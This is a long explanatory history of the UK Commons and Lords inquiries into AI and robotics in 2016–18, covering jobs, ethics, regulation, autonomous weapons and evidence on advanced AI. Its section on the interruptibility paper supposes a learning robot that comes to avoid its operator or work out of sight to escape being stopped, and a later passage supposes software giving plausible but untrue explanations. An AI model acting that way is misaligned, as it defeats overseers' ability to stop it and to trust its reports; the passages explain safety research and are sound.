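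MPs concluded that people would need to retrain throughout their working lives and that the Government had shown little leadership on this. Its Digital Strategy, due in January 2016, had still not appeared. Luckin told the MPs that schools concentrated on routine cognitive skills, which are the easiest to automate. The Government's advisory body on employment and skills had published scenarios for a more automated future in 2014. The Government did not mention these scenarios in its evidence, and in July 2016 it announced that it was closing the body.

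The chapter on robotics contains a similar complaint. In 2013 the Government had named robotics and autonomous systems as one of its "Eight Great Technologies". In March 2015 Greg Clark, then the minister for science, promised a leadership council to bring industry, universities and government together. Nobody set it up, and when MPs asked why, the Government replied that "things have moved on since then". China installed about 75,000 robots in 2015, and the UK installed 2,400. One of the research councils had tripled its spending on robotics since 2010, to £33.8 million. But the Prime Minister's Council for Science and Technology had calculated that 80% of the money for robotics research came from the European Union, which the country had voted to leave in June 2016.

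The committee wanted the leadership council established without further delay. It also asked for a government-funded national robotics strategy that included a national institute.

### The ethical and legal findings

The chapter on ethics and law opens under the heading "Safety and Control", and its first four paragraphs are about verification. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee collected warnings there, from witnesses and written submissions, that nobody had a reliable way to check a system whose behaviour changes as it learns. It then reported Osborne's view that progress was now being made.

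The committee did not recommend any research on verification, although Nick Jennings and Philip Nelson had told it that basic research was necessary and Owen Cotton-Barratt had said that too few people were working on the problem. In its conclusions, the committee listed verification with transparency, bias, accountability, privacy and safety as issues that "require ongoing monitoring", but monitoring does little to solve an unsolved scientific problem. The committee did ask for a council, a strategy and an institute for robotics.

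The committee thought that an unexplained move by AlphaGo did not matter, because little depends on a board game, but that transparency would matter more in finance or medicine. Patients, for example, might not accept a diagnosis just because an algorithm had a good record, and might want a person to justify it. MPs noted that a new European data protection law, due in 2018, would let people ask for an explanation of an automated decision about them, but after the EU referendum the committee could not tell whether the law would apply in Britain. Lawyers have since disputed how far it gives people that right.

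The main example of bias was Google's photo app, which had labelled pictures of black people as gorillas. The app had learned from example photographs, and researchers from the University of Nottingham explained that the choice of examples can reflect the biases of the people who choose them. A system trained mostly on white faces will be worse at recognising others. The committee was unsure how much attention designers were paying to this, and one academic had said that developers tended to assume algorithms were neutral.

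The discussion of liability is mostly about driverless cars. The Law Society raised the case of a car that causes one kind of harm to avoid another, and asked whether the owner, the manufacturer or the programmer should be liable. Courts could decide this case by case, but only after somebody has been harmed. The Government had proposed extending compulsory motor insurance to cover motorists who had handed full control to the vehicle. Insurers could then go to court to establish who was at fault.

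The most detailed evidence MPs heard about human control concerned autonomous weapons. Richard Moyes of Article 36 wanted a person to specify every target. The Government had told a United Nations meeting in November 2015 that it was not convinced of the value of new rules because existing humanitarian law was enough. It had said elsewhere that British weapons would always be under human control, and Article 36 wanted officials to explain what form that control would take. The committee set out both positions and made no recommendation.

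### What was left of the evidence on advanced AI

General AI first appears in paragraph 6, where the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee wrote that the technology had not yet been developed and that people still disagreed about when it might arrive and whether it was possible. The Committee then quoted the warning by Stephen Hawking and his co-authors that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be a mistake, "potentially our worst mistake ever".

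The quotation ends before Hawking and his colleagues explain that the mistake could be so serious because people might lose control of such machines. In the report, the quoted sentence follows a remark about whether general AI is possible, so a reader could easily take it as a claim that the technology will arrive. The next paragraph is about the difference between robots and AI, and the committee did not return to the warning.

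Paragraph 42 comes much closer to addressing control. As evidence of progress on verification, the committee mentioned reports that DeepMind was working with Oxford academics on a "kill switch". The Future of Humanity Institute identified this work as a paper on interruptibility by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, from the institute's collaboration with DeepMind. The committee cited a BBC news story instead of the paper and did not mention that the Oxford academics were from the same institute as Cotton-Barratt.

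Suppose a warehouse robot earns a reward for every box it delivers, and an operator sometimes stops it for safety. Each stop reduces the reward it earns. If the robot learns from the stops as it does from everything else, it may learn to avoid the operator or to work out of the operator's sight. Nobody has to program it to resist, and it does not need to be conscious or want to survive. Orseau and Armstrong looked for ways to train a system so that interruptions do not affect what it learns to prefer, and it therefore has no reason to avoid or cause them.

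Verification is meant to establish whether a system will do what its engineers intended, whereas interruptibility lets them stop it when it doesn't. The research on interruptibility would also have been a much better answer to Stringer's "Terminator" question than any he received, because it shows how an ordinary learning system could come to resist control. The committee described the aim of the work accurately but did not explain why a machine might learn to avoid its overseers. Even a perfect switch helps only if somebody notices the problem in time to use it.

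The same paragraph has one sentence on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The committee said the paper examined safety challenges and how to engineer systems that work reliably. The committee did not describe any of the problems in the paper, one of which is safe exploration, which DeepMind had raised during the visit.

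In paragraph 59 the committee wrote that some of the "more transformational impacts" of AI might still be decades away, while others, such as driverless cars, had already arrived. It said witnesses were clear that the ethical issues deserved attention now, both for this reason and because the same issues would come up in one field after another. A footnote cites an answer in which Cotton-Barratt reached the same conclusion for a different reason. In the committee's transcript of the May hearing, he was discussing general AI, which he said deserved attention even if it was decades off, because it could transform society.

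Something similar happened in paragraph 65, where the committee cited him for the claim that the UK had "intellectual leadership". At the hearing, he had asked whether there were ways to make good outcomes from very powerful AI more likely than bad ones, and then described a "small but growing research community looking into these questions". The report quotes him word for word but puts the quotation after a sentence about good governance of robotics and AI in general, which changes what "these questions" refers to. The paragraph therefore presents Britain as the world leader in this research without explaining what the researchers were worried about.

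The committee also cited Cotton-Barratt on AlphaGo, transparency, patient data and who should help to write the rules. It left out his forecast of general AI, including the 10% chance he gave for the 2020s, and his advice that new rules should survive radical improvements in the technology. It also left out his discussion with Green about value alignment, and Osborne's answer on the same subject.

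Little of this material remained in the report, as its vocabulary shows. The word "existential" occurs five times, always in the name of the Cambridge centre (once in the main text, three times in footnotes and once in the list of evidence). "Superintelligent" occurs once, in a footnote, in the title of the article by Hawking and his colleagues. "Superintelligence" does not occur.

The committee did not explain why it left out the forecast. One possible reason is that Cotton-Barratt had not named the surveys, so MPs could not check them. But Blackwood had told him at the end of the hearing that the committee might come back with questions, and it went back to the Government for clarification. The committee also included another uncertain forecast, the 35% estimate for jobs, and followed it with Knowles-Cutler's caution about what it meant. It could have included Cotton-Barratt's figures and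 followed them with Jennings's view that general AI was extremely far off.

A better explanation may be that the call for written evidence had asked about jobs and had not mentioned general AI, which most witnesses who gave a view had said was a long way off. Leaving the forecast out would then have looked like keeping to the published questions. The committee had no duty to endorse Cotton-Barratt's concerns, and giving them as much space as jobs would have misrepresented the evidence it received. But it could easily have included a paragraph setting out the disagreement. Ministers could learn from the report that people still debated when general AI might arrive, but not that a witness had reported a 10% chance of it in the 2020s.

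The Future of Humanity Institute did not complain. In its notice about the report, it highlighted the interruptibility work, the *Concrete Problems* paper and the remark about intellectual leadership.

### Too soon to regulate, but time for a commission

The committee's main conclusion on governance was that it was "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations for this nascent field", but vital to begin careful scrutiny of the ethical, legal and social questions at once. Witnesses had disagreed about how urgent new rules were. TechUK, the trade association for technology companies, warned that over-regulation could stifle innovation. Rob Buckingham, speaking about driverless cars, wanted to test first and regulate when people knew more about the problems. But Innovate UK reported a "genuine request from researchers and industries" for legal and ethical governance, and Mike Wilson of ABB Robotics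 said that standards were not keeping up with the technology.

Buckingham's advice suits driverless cars quite well, because they arrive gradually and investigators can learn from each accident before millions of the cars are on the road. It suits less well a technology whose first serious failure might be irreversible, the possibility that worried Nick Bostrom and the institutes. The committee did not distinguish between the two cases.

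The report recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence to carry out the scrutiny, based at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. One of several sources for the idea was the "Warnock-style" commission proposed in the joint submission. The philosopher Mary Warnock had led an inquiry into the ethics of IVF and embryo research in the early 1980s. Her committee recommended a licensing authority and a rule against keeping a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days, and Parliament later put both into law. At the time scientists could not keep embryos alive for nearly that long, so the rule set a limit before the technology reached it.

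Nesta, an innovation charity, had a rival plan for a Machine Intelligence Commission. It argued in its paper on the plan that the public would trust the technology only if institutions could "interrogate, inspect and influence" its development. The Oxford Martin School (2016), which housed the Future of Humanity Institute, reported that the institute had also proposed a standing body, with the broad membership Cotton-Barratt had recommended in his written note.

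The committee's version combined parts of these. Warnock's inquiry reported once and then dissolved, but the AI Commission would be permanent, which makes sense for a field that changes every year. It would include lawyers, philosophers and social scientists as well as engineers, with members from industry, charities and the public, and would run a wide programme of public dialogue. The committee had noticed that the public was not always consulted. For example, the organisers of a recent workshop, "RAS Policy and the Public", had invited policymakers, academics and industry leaders, but not the public.

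The committee did not propose giving the commission any power to inspect, so the commission would have depended on companies to tell it what they were building. It would also have been part of an institute that carried out AI research, which was a little awkward for a body that might one day advise restricting such research.

The Commission would examine the implications of "recent and potential developments in AI", establish principles for the technology, and advise the Government "of any regulation required on limits to its progression". "Its" almost certainly refers to AI, so MPs were asking for a permanent body that could consider whether the law should restrict how far AI develops, a much broader question than how to regulate particular products such as cars. Because the remit included "potential developments", the Commission could also have studied general AI.

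Cotton-Barratt and the institutes may have influenced this phrase, but the committee did not say what limits it had in mind, and nothing earlier in the report explains why AI might need any. The phrase appears only in the recommendation, which is repeated in the list of conclusions. In its summary, the committee wrote only that the Commission would "provide advice to the Government".

The press notice, reposted by WiredGov as *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016), did not mention limits either. In it Mathias said that AI had "some way to go" before it resembled the robots in *Star Wars*, but that science fiction was slowly becoming fact. She said that the Partnership on AI, recently formed by Google, Amazon and other companies, did not absolve the Government of its responsibilities. She compared the proposed Commission with Warnock's, according to Alphr's *Government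 not ready for the impact of artificial intelligence, MPs claim*.

### How the Government replied

On 21 October, before the Government had replied, the Alan Turing Institute's chief executive, Sir Alan Wilson, wrote to the committee's new chair, Stephen Metcalfe. He repeated most of the recommendation, including the phrase about limits, and said the institute would welcome the chance to lead the creation of the Commission if the recommendation went ahead. Metcalfe said he was pleased that it was ready to do so. The offer depended on a decision that neither man could make, but Tech Monitor reported the exchange as a big step towards an AI ethics board.

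Ministers seem to have been focused on other matters. The Prime Minister referred briefly to the Commons inquiry in a letter of 30 November to her scientific advisers, who had sent her their own report on robotics and AI. She wrote that the MPs' report made the case for more coordination through a government strategy and highlighted the importance of science and mathematics skills (10 Downing Street, 2016). That is a fair description of what the committee wrote about robotics and education.

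On the day the MPs' report came out, the Royal Society (2016) announced that it and the British Academy were carrying out a rapid review of how to govern data science and machine learning. In December a member asked the Government whether the recommendations of a recent White House report on AI applied to the UK. In its written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Government referred to the joint review and to the Royal Society's separate project on machine learning, and said that initial recommendations were expected in 2017.

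Both academies had relevant expertise, and waiting a few months for their advice was reasonable. The Government's reply described their aim as recommending arrangements for governing data, which covers much of what the committee had written about privacy and bias. But that is very different from advising on limits to the development of AI, and the academies' review was a single project rather than a standing body.

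UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* dates the formal government response to 16 January 2017, 96 days after the report and about five weeks past the two-month target. The next day the co-chairs of the academies' project, Ottoline Leyser and Genevra Richardson, commented on it in a statement from the Royal Society (2017), welcoming the Government's "signal" that it would draw on expertise to find the best principles and soundest regulation for technologies like AI. That signal committed ministers to very little, and they never set up the Commission.

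The committee had little time to press them, because its inquiry closed on 3 May 2017, when Parliament dissolved for a general election. By then the Government had started to approach AI mainly through industrial policy. In a later Lords debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)* (2018), a minister listed the steps that followed: an independent review of AI by Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti in October 2017, and an industrial strategy in November. The Government then divided the work between a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an Office for Artificial Intelligence and an AI Council. According to WiredGov's *Government's response to the Lords Select Committee AI report* (2018), together they were meant to meet the Government's "Grand Challenge" on AI and data and make the UK a global leader in AI.

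## The Lords inquiry of 2017–18 and its recommendations

On 29 June 2017, eight weeks after the dissolution of Parliament ended the Commons inquiry, the House of Lords appointed a select committee "to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of advances in artificial intelligence". AI was the committee's only subject, and its report of April 2018 is far more detailed than the MPs' report.

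### The committee and its evidence

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, chaired a committee of 13 peers. The members included the sociologist Lord Giddens, the film producer Lord Puttnam, the science writer Viscount Ridley, the broadcaster Baroness Bakewell and the Bishop of Oxford. The other seven were Baroness Grender, Baroness Rock, Lord Hollick, Lord Holmes of Richmond, Lord Levene, Lord St John of Bletso and Lord Swinfen. The computer scientist Mateja Jamnik was their specialist adviser, and the company ASI Data Science taught them how to program a neural network.

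The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence began by asking its witnesses five questions: how AI affects everyday life and how this is likely to change, what opportunities it offers the UK, what risks it might bring and how to avoid them, how to engage the public responsibly, and what ethical issues it raises. The question about risks was broader than anything the MPs had asked in 2016. Witnesses who wanted to discuss losing control of very capable machines could answer it directly, instead of treating the subject as a matter of ethics.

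The committee received 223 pieces of written evidence, more than three times as many as the MPs had, and questioned 57 witnesses in 22 sessions between October and December 2017. Two of the witnesses were ministers, Matt Hancock and Lord Henley, whereas the MPs had heard from none. The committee also visited DeepMind in September, companies and academics in Cambridge in November, a BBC technology team a few days later, and the trade association techUK in December, where it talked with companies.

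The committee's report begins with an imaginary day. A phone picks the best moment to wake its owner, an MP claims somebody has faked a video of her, a hospital reads a chest x-ray within minutes, and a bank's telephone agent called Sarah turns out to be software. According to the committee, all of this was already in use or about to be. The summary describes many of the hopes and fears about AI, including those about superintelligence, as "out of kilter with reality", and the real risks as "far more mundane, yet still pressing".

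### Five principles and a summit

The committee wanted a code of ethics for every industry that develops or uses AI. It proposed five principles as the basis, which UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords committee* sets out in full. Slightly reworded, they are:

1. People should develop AI for the common good and benefit of humanity.
2. AI should operate on principles of intelligibility and fairness.
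3. Nobody should use AI to weaken the privacy or data rights of a person, a family or a community.
4. Every citizen should be entitled to an education that lets them flourish mentally, emotionally and economically alongside AI.
5. Nobody should ever give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings.

The first four principles are hard to disagree with, which makes it easier for many industries and countries to adopt the code but gives an engineer little guidance. Only a government could deliver the fourth. The fifth is more definite and might be harder to keep. In the committee's story, the customer speaks to Sarah for some time before realising that she isn't a person, is a little unnerved, and decides not to mind. If this counts as deceiving a human being, the fifth principle forbids something the committee had just described as part of ordinary life.

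The committee separately recommended that companies set up a voluntary scheme for telling consumers when AI is making significant or sensitive decisions about them. It warned companies to learn from AdChoices, an earlier voluntary scheme for online advertising, which it called "largely ineffective". It did not say what would make companies take the new scheme more seriously.

The committee meant its principles for other countries too. Goldman Sachs had estimated that between early 2012 and mid-2016 the United States invested about $18.2 billion in AI, China $2.6 billion and the UK $850 million. The committee accepted that Britain was unlikely to match the two larger countries, but thought it could lead by example on ethics because it had strong universities and a respected legal system. It therefore asked the Government to convene a global summit, together with the government-sponsored AI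 organisations of other leading countries, to agree norms for the design, development, regulation and deployment of AI. Other countries would not have to follow Britain's lead, but a summit would cost much less than competing on investment.

### Existing regulators, and a crowd of new bodies

Witnesses disagreed about regulation. Some thought existing law was enough, some wanted immediate action, and others preferred to go cautiously and in stages. TechUK argued that most concerns were really about data, which data protection law already covered. The Law Society said that AI was still in its infancy and that it would be better to wait and see what forms it took.

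The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence concluded that AI-specific regulation was "not appropriate at this stage", and that existing regulators were best placed to deal with AI in their own sectors if the Government gave them enough funding and power. A good argument for this is that a medical regulator already knows what a dangerous diagnosis looks like, while a new AI regulator would have to learn that and the equivalent for every other industry. The approach works less well for systems that span several sectors. If one program gives medical, legal and financial advice, several regulators are each responsible for part of it, and perhaps none is responsible for the program as a whole.

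At least one member has since wanted Parliament to go further. In a Lords debate in June 2026, Lord Holmes called for a cross-sector AI regulation bill "now", according to Hansard (2026). Like the 2018 code, the bill he wanted would be based on principles, but it would give its principles legal force.

While the committee was taking evidence, the Government announced an AI Council, an Office for Artificial Intelligence and a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Nicola Perrin, a witness, had already complained of "a proliferation of different bodies" and asked the peers not to suggest another. They followed her advice and recommended that the Office for AI coordinate the others and write a national policy framework, that the Government make clear which Cabinet member was responsible for it, and that people know where to complain about someone's use of AI.

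The committee was most wary of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Hancock said the Centre would not be a regulator, but he compared it with the authority that licenses fertility clinics, which is a regulator, and the Government meant to put the Centre on a statutory footing. The committee warned ministers against creating a regulator by accident, though it added that the plans could serve as a blueprint if Britain ever needed one. The Centre was also supposed to publicly promote the benefits of AI, a role that is hard to reconcile with giving independent advice on AI ethics.

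Hancock said he had not given this work to the Alan Turing Institute, where the MPs had wanted to base their AI commission, because he wanted the institute to take money from industry and develop AI for companies. He thought a different body should consider the ethics. The institute instead became the national research centre for AI. Jérôme Pesenti, who had co-written the government review that recommended this, said it was chosen for its name, because Turing was one of the most recognised names in AI. The peers welcomed the decision but insisted that it must not be "simply a matter of rebranding". They asked the Government to ensure the institute had enough money and to review whether its reliance on seconded staff still suited it.

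### Systems that nobody can explain

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence went furthest on intelligibility. Deep learning systems pass information through many layers of simple processing units, and even their developers cannot always be sure which factors led to a particular result. The MPs had noted this problem in 2016 but recommended little. The peers distinguished two possible remedies. Technical transparency lets experts inspect how a system works, for example by reading its source code. Explainability means the system can give the information and logic behind a decision in a form people understand.

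Making a system transparent does not always explain its decisions. Suppose a bank's software refuses somebody a mortgage. An expert could read every line of the code and still not know why, because the decision also depends on the data the software learned from and on what the applicant entered. The applicant would probably rather hear that the refusal was due to two missed payments last year. The committee thought explainability would usually be more useful to ordinary people than transparency, and that full transparency might be impossible for some systems. In certain safety-critical cases, however, it wanted regulators to be able to insist on more transparent kinds of AI, even if these were less powerful and less accurate.

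The committee said that nobody should deploy an AI system that could have a substantial impact on a person's life unless it can generate a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. It accepted that deep neural networks could not always do this, and that some uses might have to wait. Witnesses had asked for AI systems to be highly intelligible when used in court decisions, healthcare, loans and insurance, driverless cars and weapons.

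Several witnesses had argued against such a rule. Some thought it unrealistic to expect more of machines than of people, who often cannot explain their own decisions well. Others said that using only techniques people fully understand would limit what AI could achieve. A group at the University of Edinburgh, which considered decisions by deep learning "completely unintelligible", suggested licensing critical systems that passed standard tests, regardless of how they worked internally. This would let patients benefit from an opaque but accurate diagnostic system, but it depends on the tests covering whatever the system meets later. The statistical record that Owen Cotton-Barratt had discussed with the MPs has the same weakness.

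The committee's rule does not say how anyone would check an explanation. A program might learn to give reasons that satisfy people even when they are untrue. If the mortgage software had really reacted to the applicant's postcode, an explanation about missed payments would be easy to understand but wrong.

The committee was also worried about a gap in the Data Protection Bill, then before Parliament. The bill's safeguards applied to significant decisions that a machine made alone. Michael Veale, a researcher at University College London, pointed out that few such decisions exist. More often, software advises a person, such as a social worker looking for signs of child abuse, and the person decides. French law already covered such software-assisted decisions by public bodies. The committee shared Veale's concern, but it recommended that the new Centre produce guidance on intelligibility.

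The second principle also covered fairness. A system that learns from a company's past hiring will tend to repeat its interviewers' prejudices. The peers followed up the case of Google's photo app, which had labelled black people as gorillas. Nearly three years later, Google had not fixed the fault but had stopped the app from searching for gorillas. The peers also heard about COMPAS, software that American judges used to assess defendants' risk of reoffending. Investigators had found that it often overestimated the risk for black defendants and underestimated it for white ones. The committee wanted public money for tools that test training data for bias, with applications for funding open by spring 2019.

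### Data and the large technology companies

Machine learning needs data, and the largest companies already had the most. A product with many users collects more data, which improves the product and attracts more users, so smaller firms find it very hard to catch up. Assembling a large dataset from scratch is expensive. At its peak, the ImageNet project employed 48,940 people in 167 countries to sort a public collection of about 14 million images.

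Some witnesses denied that this amounted to monopoly. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, said that a customer who gives data to one company can give the same data to another. That is true of a name and address, but less so of ten years of search history, which nobody can easily hand over. IBM thought competition authorities could deal with any abuse after it happened. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence did not accuse any company of wrongdoing, but it urged the Government and the Competition and Markets Authority to review proactively how the big technology companies were using data.

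The committee also wanted smaller firms to have more data. Transport for London had published its live bus and train times, and other companies had used them to build travel apps. The committee recommended that public bodies release more data like this where appropriate. It was more cautious about the National Health Service (NHS), whose records are among the most complete in the world. Mike Lynch, a technology entrepreneur, warned that the NHS could give its data away and then find companies holding it "to ransom" when they sold the resulting systems back. The committee asked for a national framework for sharing NHS data by the end of 2018, so that hospitals would not have to negotiate alone. It also asked for the NHS to digitise its records by 2022.

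A government review had proposed "data trusts", which are agreed arrangements for sharing data between organisations. The committee noted that people whose data was in a trust would have no say in what happened to it, and recommended giving them representation. Olivier Thereaux of the Open Data Institute told the committee that AI is very efficient at identifying people in supposedly anonymous records by comparing them with other datasets. Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, replied that anonymisation need not be perfect, only sufficient. The committee agreed with her, though it expected methods to need constant updating.

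### Jobs, skills and start-ups

The peers heard many forecasts about employment but had little confidence in any of them. Estimates of the share of jobs at risk in countries like Britain ranged from 10% to 50% over the next 10 to 20 years. The accountancy firm PwC put the share at up to 30% by the 2030s, but expected growth to create enough new jobs to offset the losses. A witness from the call centre industry predicted that the industry would need 40% fewer people by 2020 and 70% fewer by 2025. Richard Susskind, who writes about technology and the professions, called many of the predictions "entirely unreliable". He pointed out that employers rarely automate a job as it stands, because they tend to reorganise the work around the new technology.

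The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence concluded that all forecasts of AI's effect on jobs were "inevitably speculative", but still recommended action. It wanted industry to match public funding for the National Retraining Scheme, which the Government had announced with an initial £64 million. This is a sensible precaution because retraining is useful even if the forecasts are wrong, though it may not be enough if they are right. Susskind doubted that lorry drivers who lost their jobs to driverless vehicles could easily retrain as software engineers.

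Schools were a harder question because subjects compete for teaching time. Some witnesses wanted much more computer science, but Andrew Orlowski, a journalist, complained that his children studied algorithms every week and history only once or twice a term. The committee wanted all children to learn enough to live with AI, a smaller number to study it in depth, and the ethical design and use of technology to become part of the curriculum.

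The committee's recommendations for business were more conventional. Britain had many AI start-ups, but they tended to sell to American companies before they had grown, as DeepMind had done for a reported £650 million. The committee asked for a growth fund, more visas for skilled workers, a scheme for government and industry to share the cost of PhDs, and public purchasing that favoured British AI firms.

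### Legal liability and misuse

English courts usually decide who must pay for an accident by asking whether someone behaved reasonably and could have foreseen the harm. The law firm Kemp Little told the peers that AI challenges both tests. If a system learns after its sale and does something its makers did not expect, it may be hard to show that anyone was careless.

Chris Reed, a law professor, was not worried, because a person always chooses to use the machine and the court can hold that person responsible. He admitted that designers in another country might have the necessary information, which would make cases "horribly expensive, slow, and very difficult". Karen Yeung, another law professor, thought that courts would find answers, but only after somebody had been hurt. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence could not tell whether the law needed to change and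 asked the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, to find out as soon as possible. The European Parliament had gone further in 2017 and asked for a study of whether robots should have their own legal status. The committee described that idea but did not adopt it.

The committee also considered deliberate misuse of AI. The Future of Humanity Institute gave evidence on "spear phishing", in which a criminal tailors a fraudulent email to one victim. Writing these emails takes time, and criminals could target far more people with software that wrote them automatically. Researchers at the Leverhulme Centre in Cambridge suggested that scientists should keep around 1% of AI research unpublished because the risk of misuse was too high. Mark Briers of the Alan Turing Institute preferred guidelines to firm rules.

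The committee recommended that universities and research councils fund AI research only if applicants explain how others might misuse it and what they will do to prevent this. The idea is practical and makes researchers think about harm before they start, but it doesn't cover companies that pay for their own research instead of applying for grants. The committee had itself observed that leadership in AI research had passed from universities and governments to private companies.

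### Autonomous weapons

In 2016 the MPs set out the arguments about autonomous weapons but made no recommendation. The peers found a specific problem with the Ministry of Defence's definition of these weapons, though they did not study the whole subject either.

Ministry of Defence guidance issued in September 2017 distinguished automated from autonomous systems. An automated system responds to its sensors by following rules set in advance, so anyone who knows the rules can predict what it will do. An autonomous system is "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". It works out how to achieve the result its commanders want, and can choose between courses of action without depending on human oversight.

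A drone could circle over an area, compare the vehicles below with a stored description of a tank, and fire when it finds a match, without anyone approving the shot. The ministry's definition would make this drone merely automated, because it follows its rules and understands nothing about what its commanders want. The United States would call it autonomous, because once activated it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention.

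The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence printed eight other states' definitions, which it took from evidence by Noel Sharkey, a professor of robotics at Sheffield. The table summarises six of them alongside the British one.

| State | What makes a weapon autonomous |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | It understands higher-level intent and can choose how to act without depending on human oversight |
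| United States | Once active, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention |
| Norway | It searches for, identifies and attacks targets, including people, with no human operator intervening |
| Netherlands | It selects and attacks targets that fit set characteristics, after a human decision to deploy it, and nobody can stop the attack once launched |
| France | It has no link at all with the military chain of command |
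| Italy | It makes decisions from its own learning and rules, adapts independently of its programming, and is entirely beyond human control |
| Austria | It works with less human control than traditional weapons, or none |

The committee found the British definition "clearly out of step" with most others. The others are about how much control people have over the weapon, while the British one is also about what the machine can understand. The peers thought it might imply some degree of sentience. Perhaps they read too much into it, because a machine might act correctly on a general instruction without feeling anything, but no weapon in 2017 could act on such an instruction.

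This mattered because the ministry wrote in the same guidance that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any, and that such weapons probably would not exist for many years, if at all. A promise not to build weapons that may never exist would restrict Britain very little, and would leave it free to build the drone in the example. Sharkey said that the ministry had set the bar so high that the definition was effectively meaningless. He noted that BAE Systems described Taranis, the experimental British drone it made, as autonomous. He said that arms manufacturers tend to exaggerate the autonomy of their weapons when selling them and play it down when the United Nations asks.

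The ministry's distinction had some merit, though. Major Kitty McKendrick, a visiting fellow at the think tank Chatham House, also thought that a weapon was not genuinely autonomous if people had set it to look for certain features, because it was following a predictable program. Predictability matters a great deal to a commander. Even Sharkey objected when an executive from the defence company Thales called the Israeli Harpy drone autonomous. The Harpy can loiter over an area and select which target to attack, but Sharkey thought its computing was too simple.

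The committee's own evidence on deep learning supports a better objection to the distinction. If the drone learned to recognise tanks from thousands of photographs, nobody wrote or can state the rules it uses. Its output is not reliably predictable, so it does not fit the ministry's description of an automated system. It does not fit the description of an autonomous system either, because it doesn't understand anybody's intentions. The ministry therefore had no category for what was probably the most likely kind of new weapon.

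The definition also affected diplomacy. In April 2016, 94 countries recommended formal talks on lethal autonomous weapons under a United Nations convention. By the end of 2017, 22 of them supported a ban. The British Government opposed one, arguing that existing international law was enough. The committee took no side on the ban, but it said that Britain could not contribute much to the talks while its definition differed from nearly everyone else's. It recommended that a panel of military and AI experts agree a new definition within eight months that was the same as, or similar to, the one used by the rest of the world.

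When the peers raised the subject with Hancock, he replied that no internationally agreed definition existed. The table suggests he was right. Austria's definition might cover a great many modern weapons, while France's would exclude a drone with a working radio link. "The rest of the world" had therefore not agreed on a definition that Britain could simply copy. A panel could still have chosen a definition based on human control, as almost every other state had, which would have met the committee's main complaint.

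The fifth principle would never allow AI the autonomous power to hurt or destroy people, but how much it forbids depends on what "autonomous" means. Under the ministry's definition, no existing weapon would break the principle, so the Government could accept it and change nothing. Under the American definition, it would rule out the drone in the example and perhaps weapons that armies already had. The committee did not say which definition it intended, or whether it meant its code to apply to the armed forces. It also did not support a ban, which is hard to reconcile with the word "never" in the principle. It may have thought that 13 peers from different parties could agree on nothing beyond a definition.

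### How the press and lawyers received the report

Most early coverage was about ethics. On the day of publication, a legal technology news site's story on the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence led with the AI code. Artificial Lawyer's *UK's House of Lords Publishes Landmark Report on AI Impact* (2018) praised the report in its headline but observed that it kept to the main themes of jobs and ethics and contained little for law firms about the AI they were starting to buy. Bird & Bird's *Artificial Intelligence in the UK*, a law firm's summary for clients, highlighted the warning about technology giants and the decision against a new regulator. It called the recommendation that the Government support AI businesses unsurprising.

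Another law firm, CMS, made two more serious criticisms in a note on the report of the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. The first was that nobody had set aside specific resources to put the five principles into practice. The committee could answer that it had asked the Government to fund existing regulators properly, but these regulators enforce the law, and the code was not law, so the criticism seems fair. CMS also doubted whether Britain could enforce data protection, or bargain effectively over it, after leaving the European Union. The peers had written that Britain planned to follow the EU's new data protection rules whatever happened with Brexit. Keeping the same rules would not give a country outside the EU the same influence over an American technology company.

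The recommendation on weapons was easy to miss. It is not in the report's opening summary or among the main conclusions in Parliament's press notice, which mentions the subject only through the wording of the fifth principle. When CMS explained that principle to its clients, it wrote about cyber security and data sabotage but not weapons.

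## What the Lords were told about superintelligence and how they weighed it

In 2016 nobody explained to MPs why a very capable machine with a badly chosen goal might resist people who tried to correct it. The Lords invited Nick Bostrom, who had made this argument in *Superintelligence*, to their first hearing, but he did not repeat it there. The peers asked him about the next ten years, and he mostly kept to that question. Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist on the same panel, told them that general AI was not in sight, and the peers relied on his evidence in their April 2018 report.

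### Written evidence on long-term risk

The committee published about 200 items of evidence online on 11 October 2017, the day after that hearing. AI Business' *UK House of Lords AI Committee Releases Massive Bank of Statements* (2017) listed the governments of China, Japan and Canada among the contributors, along with hundreds of academics and universities. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Written evidence volume* (2018) followed on 18 April, two days after the report.

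Simon Beard's submission for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge devoted a third of its outline to catastrophe. He had help from three colleagues there, one researcher at the Leverhulme Centre and one at the University of New Hampshire. In the first section, on the benefits of AI, Beard argued that the peers should care about who received those benefits as well as how large they were. Starting with this point about inequality suggests that the centre did not see present and future problems as competing for attention.

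The second section discussed the "catastrophic risk" that future advances in AI could pose. This term is broader than existential risk because it also covers disasters from which civilisation would recover. Beard offered the section as an answer to the committee's question about ethical implications, although the peers, unlike the MPs, had also asked directly about risks.

In the third section, Beard considered how governments might reduce the risks and warned that intervention could also make them worse. For example, a government that feared falling behind a rival might pay its companies to build faster and test less. The warning had some bearing on the committee's work, because the peers began their report by concluding that Britain could be among the world leaders in developing AI.

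The Leverhulme Centre sent its own submission, which its director, Stephen Cave, mainly wrote. Staff from both Cambridge centres contributed to it, so the two submissions were not independent. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom ran at Oxford, also wrote to the committee. The institute suggested that the Government could begin by committing to AI research and development "for the common good", which would show that Britain was leading on the governance of AI.

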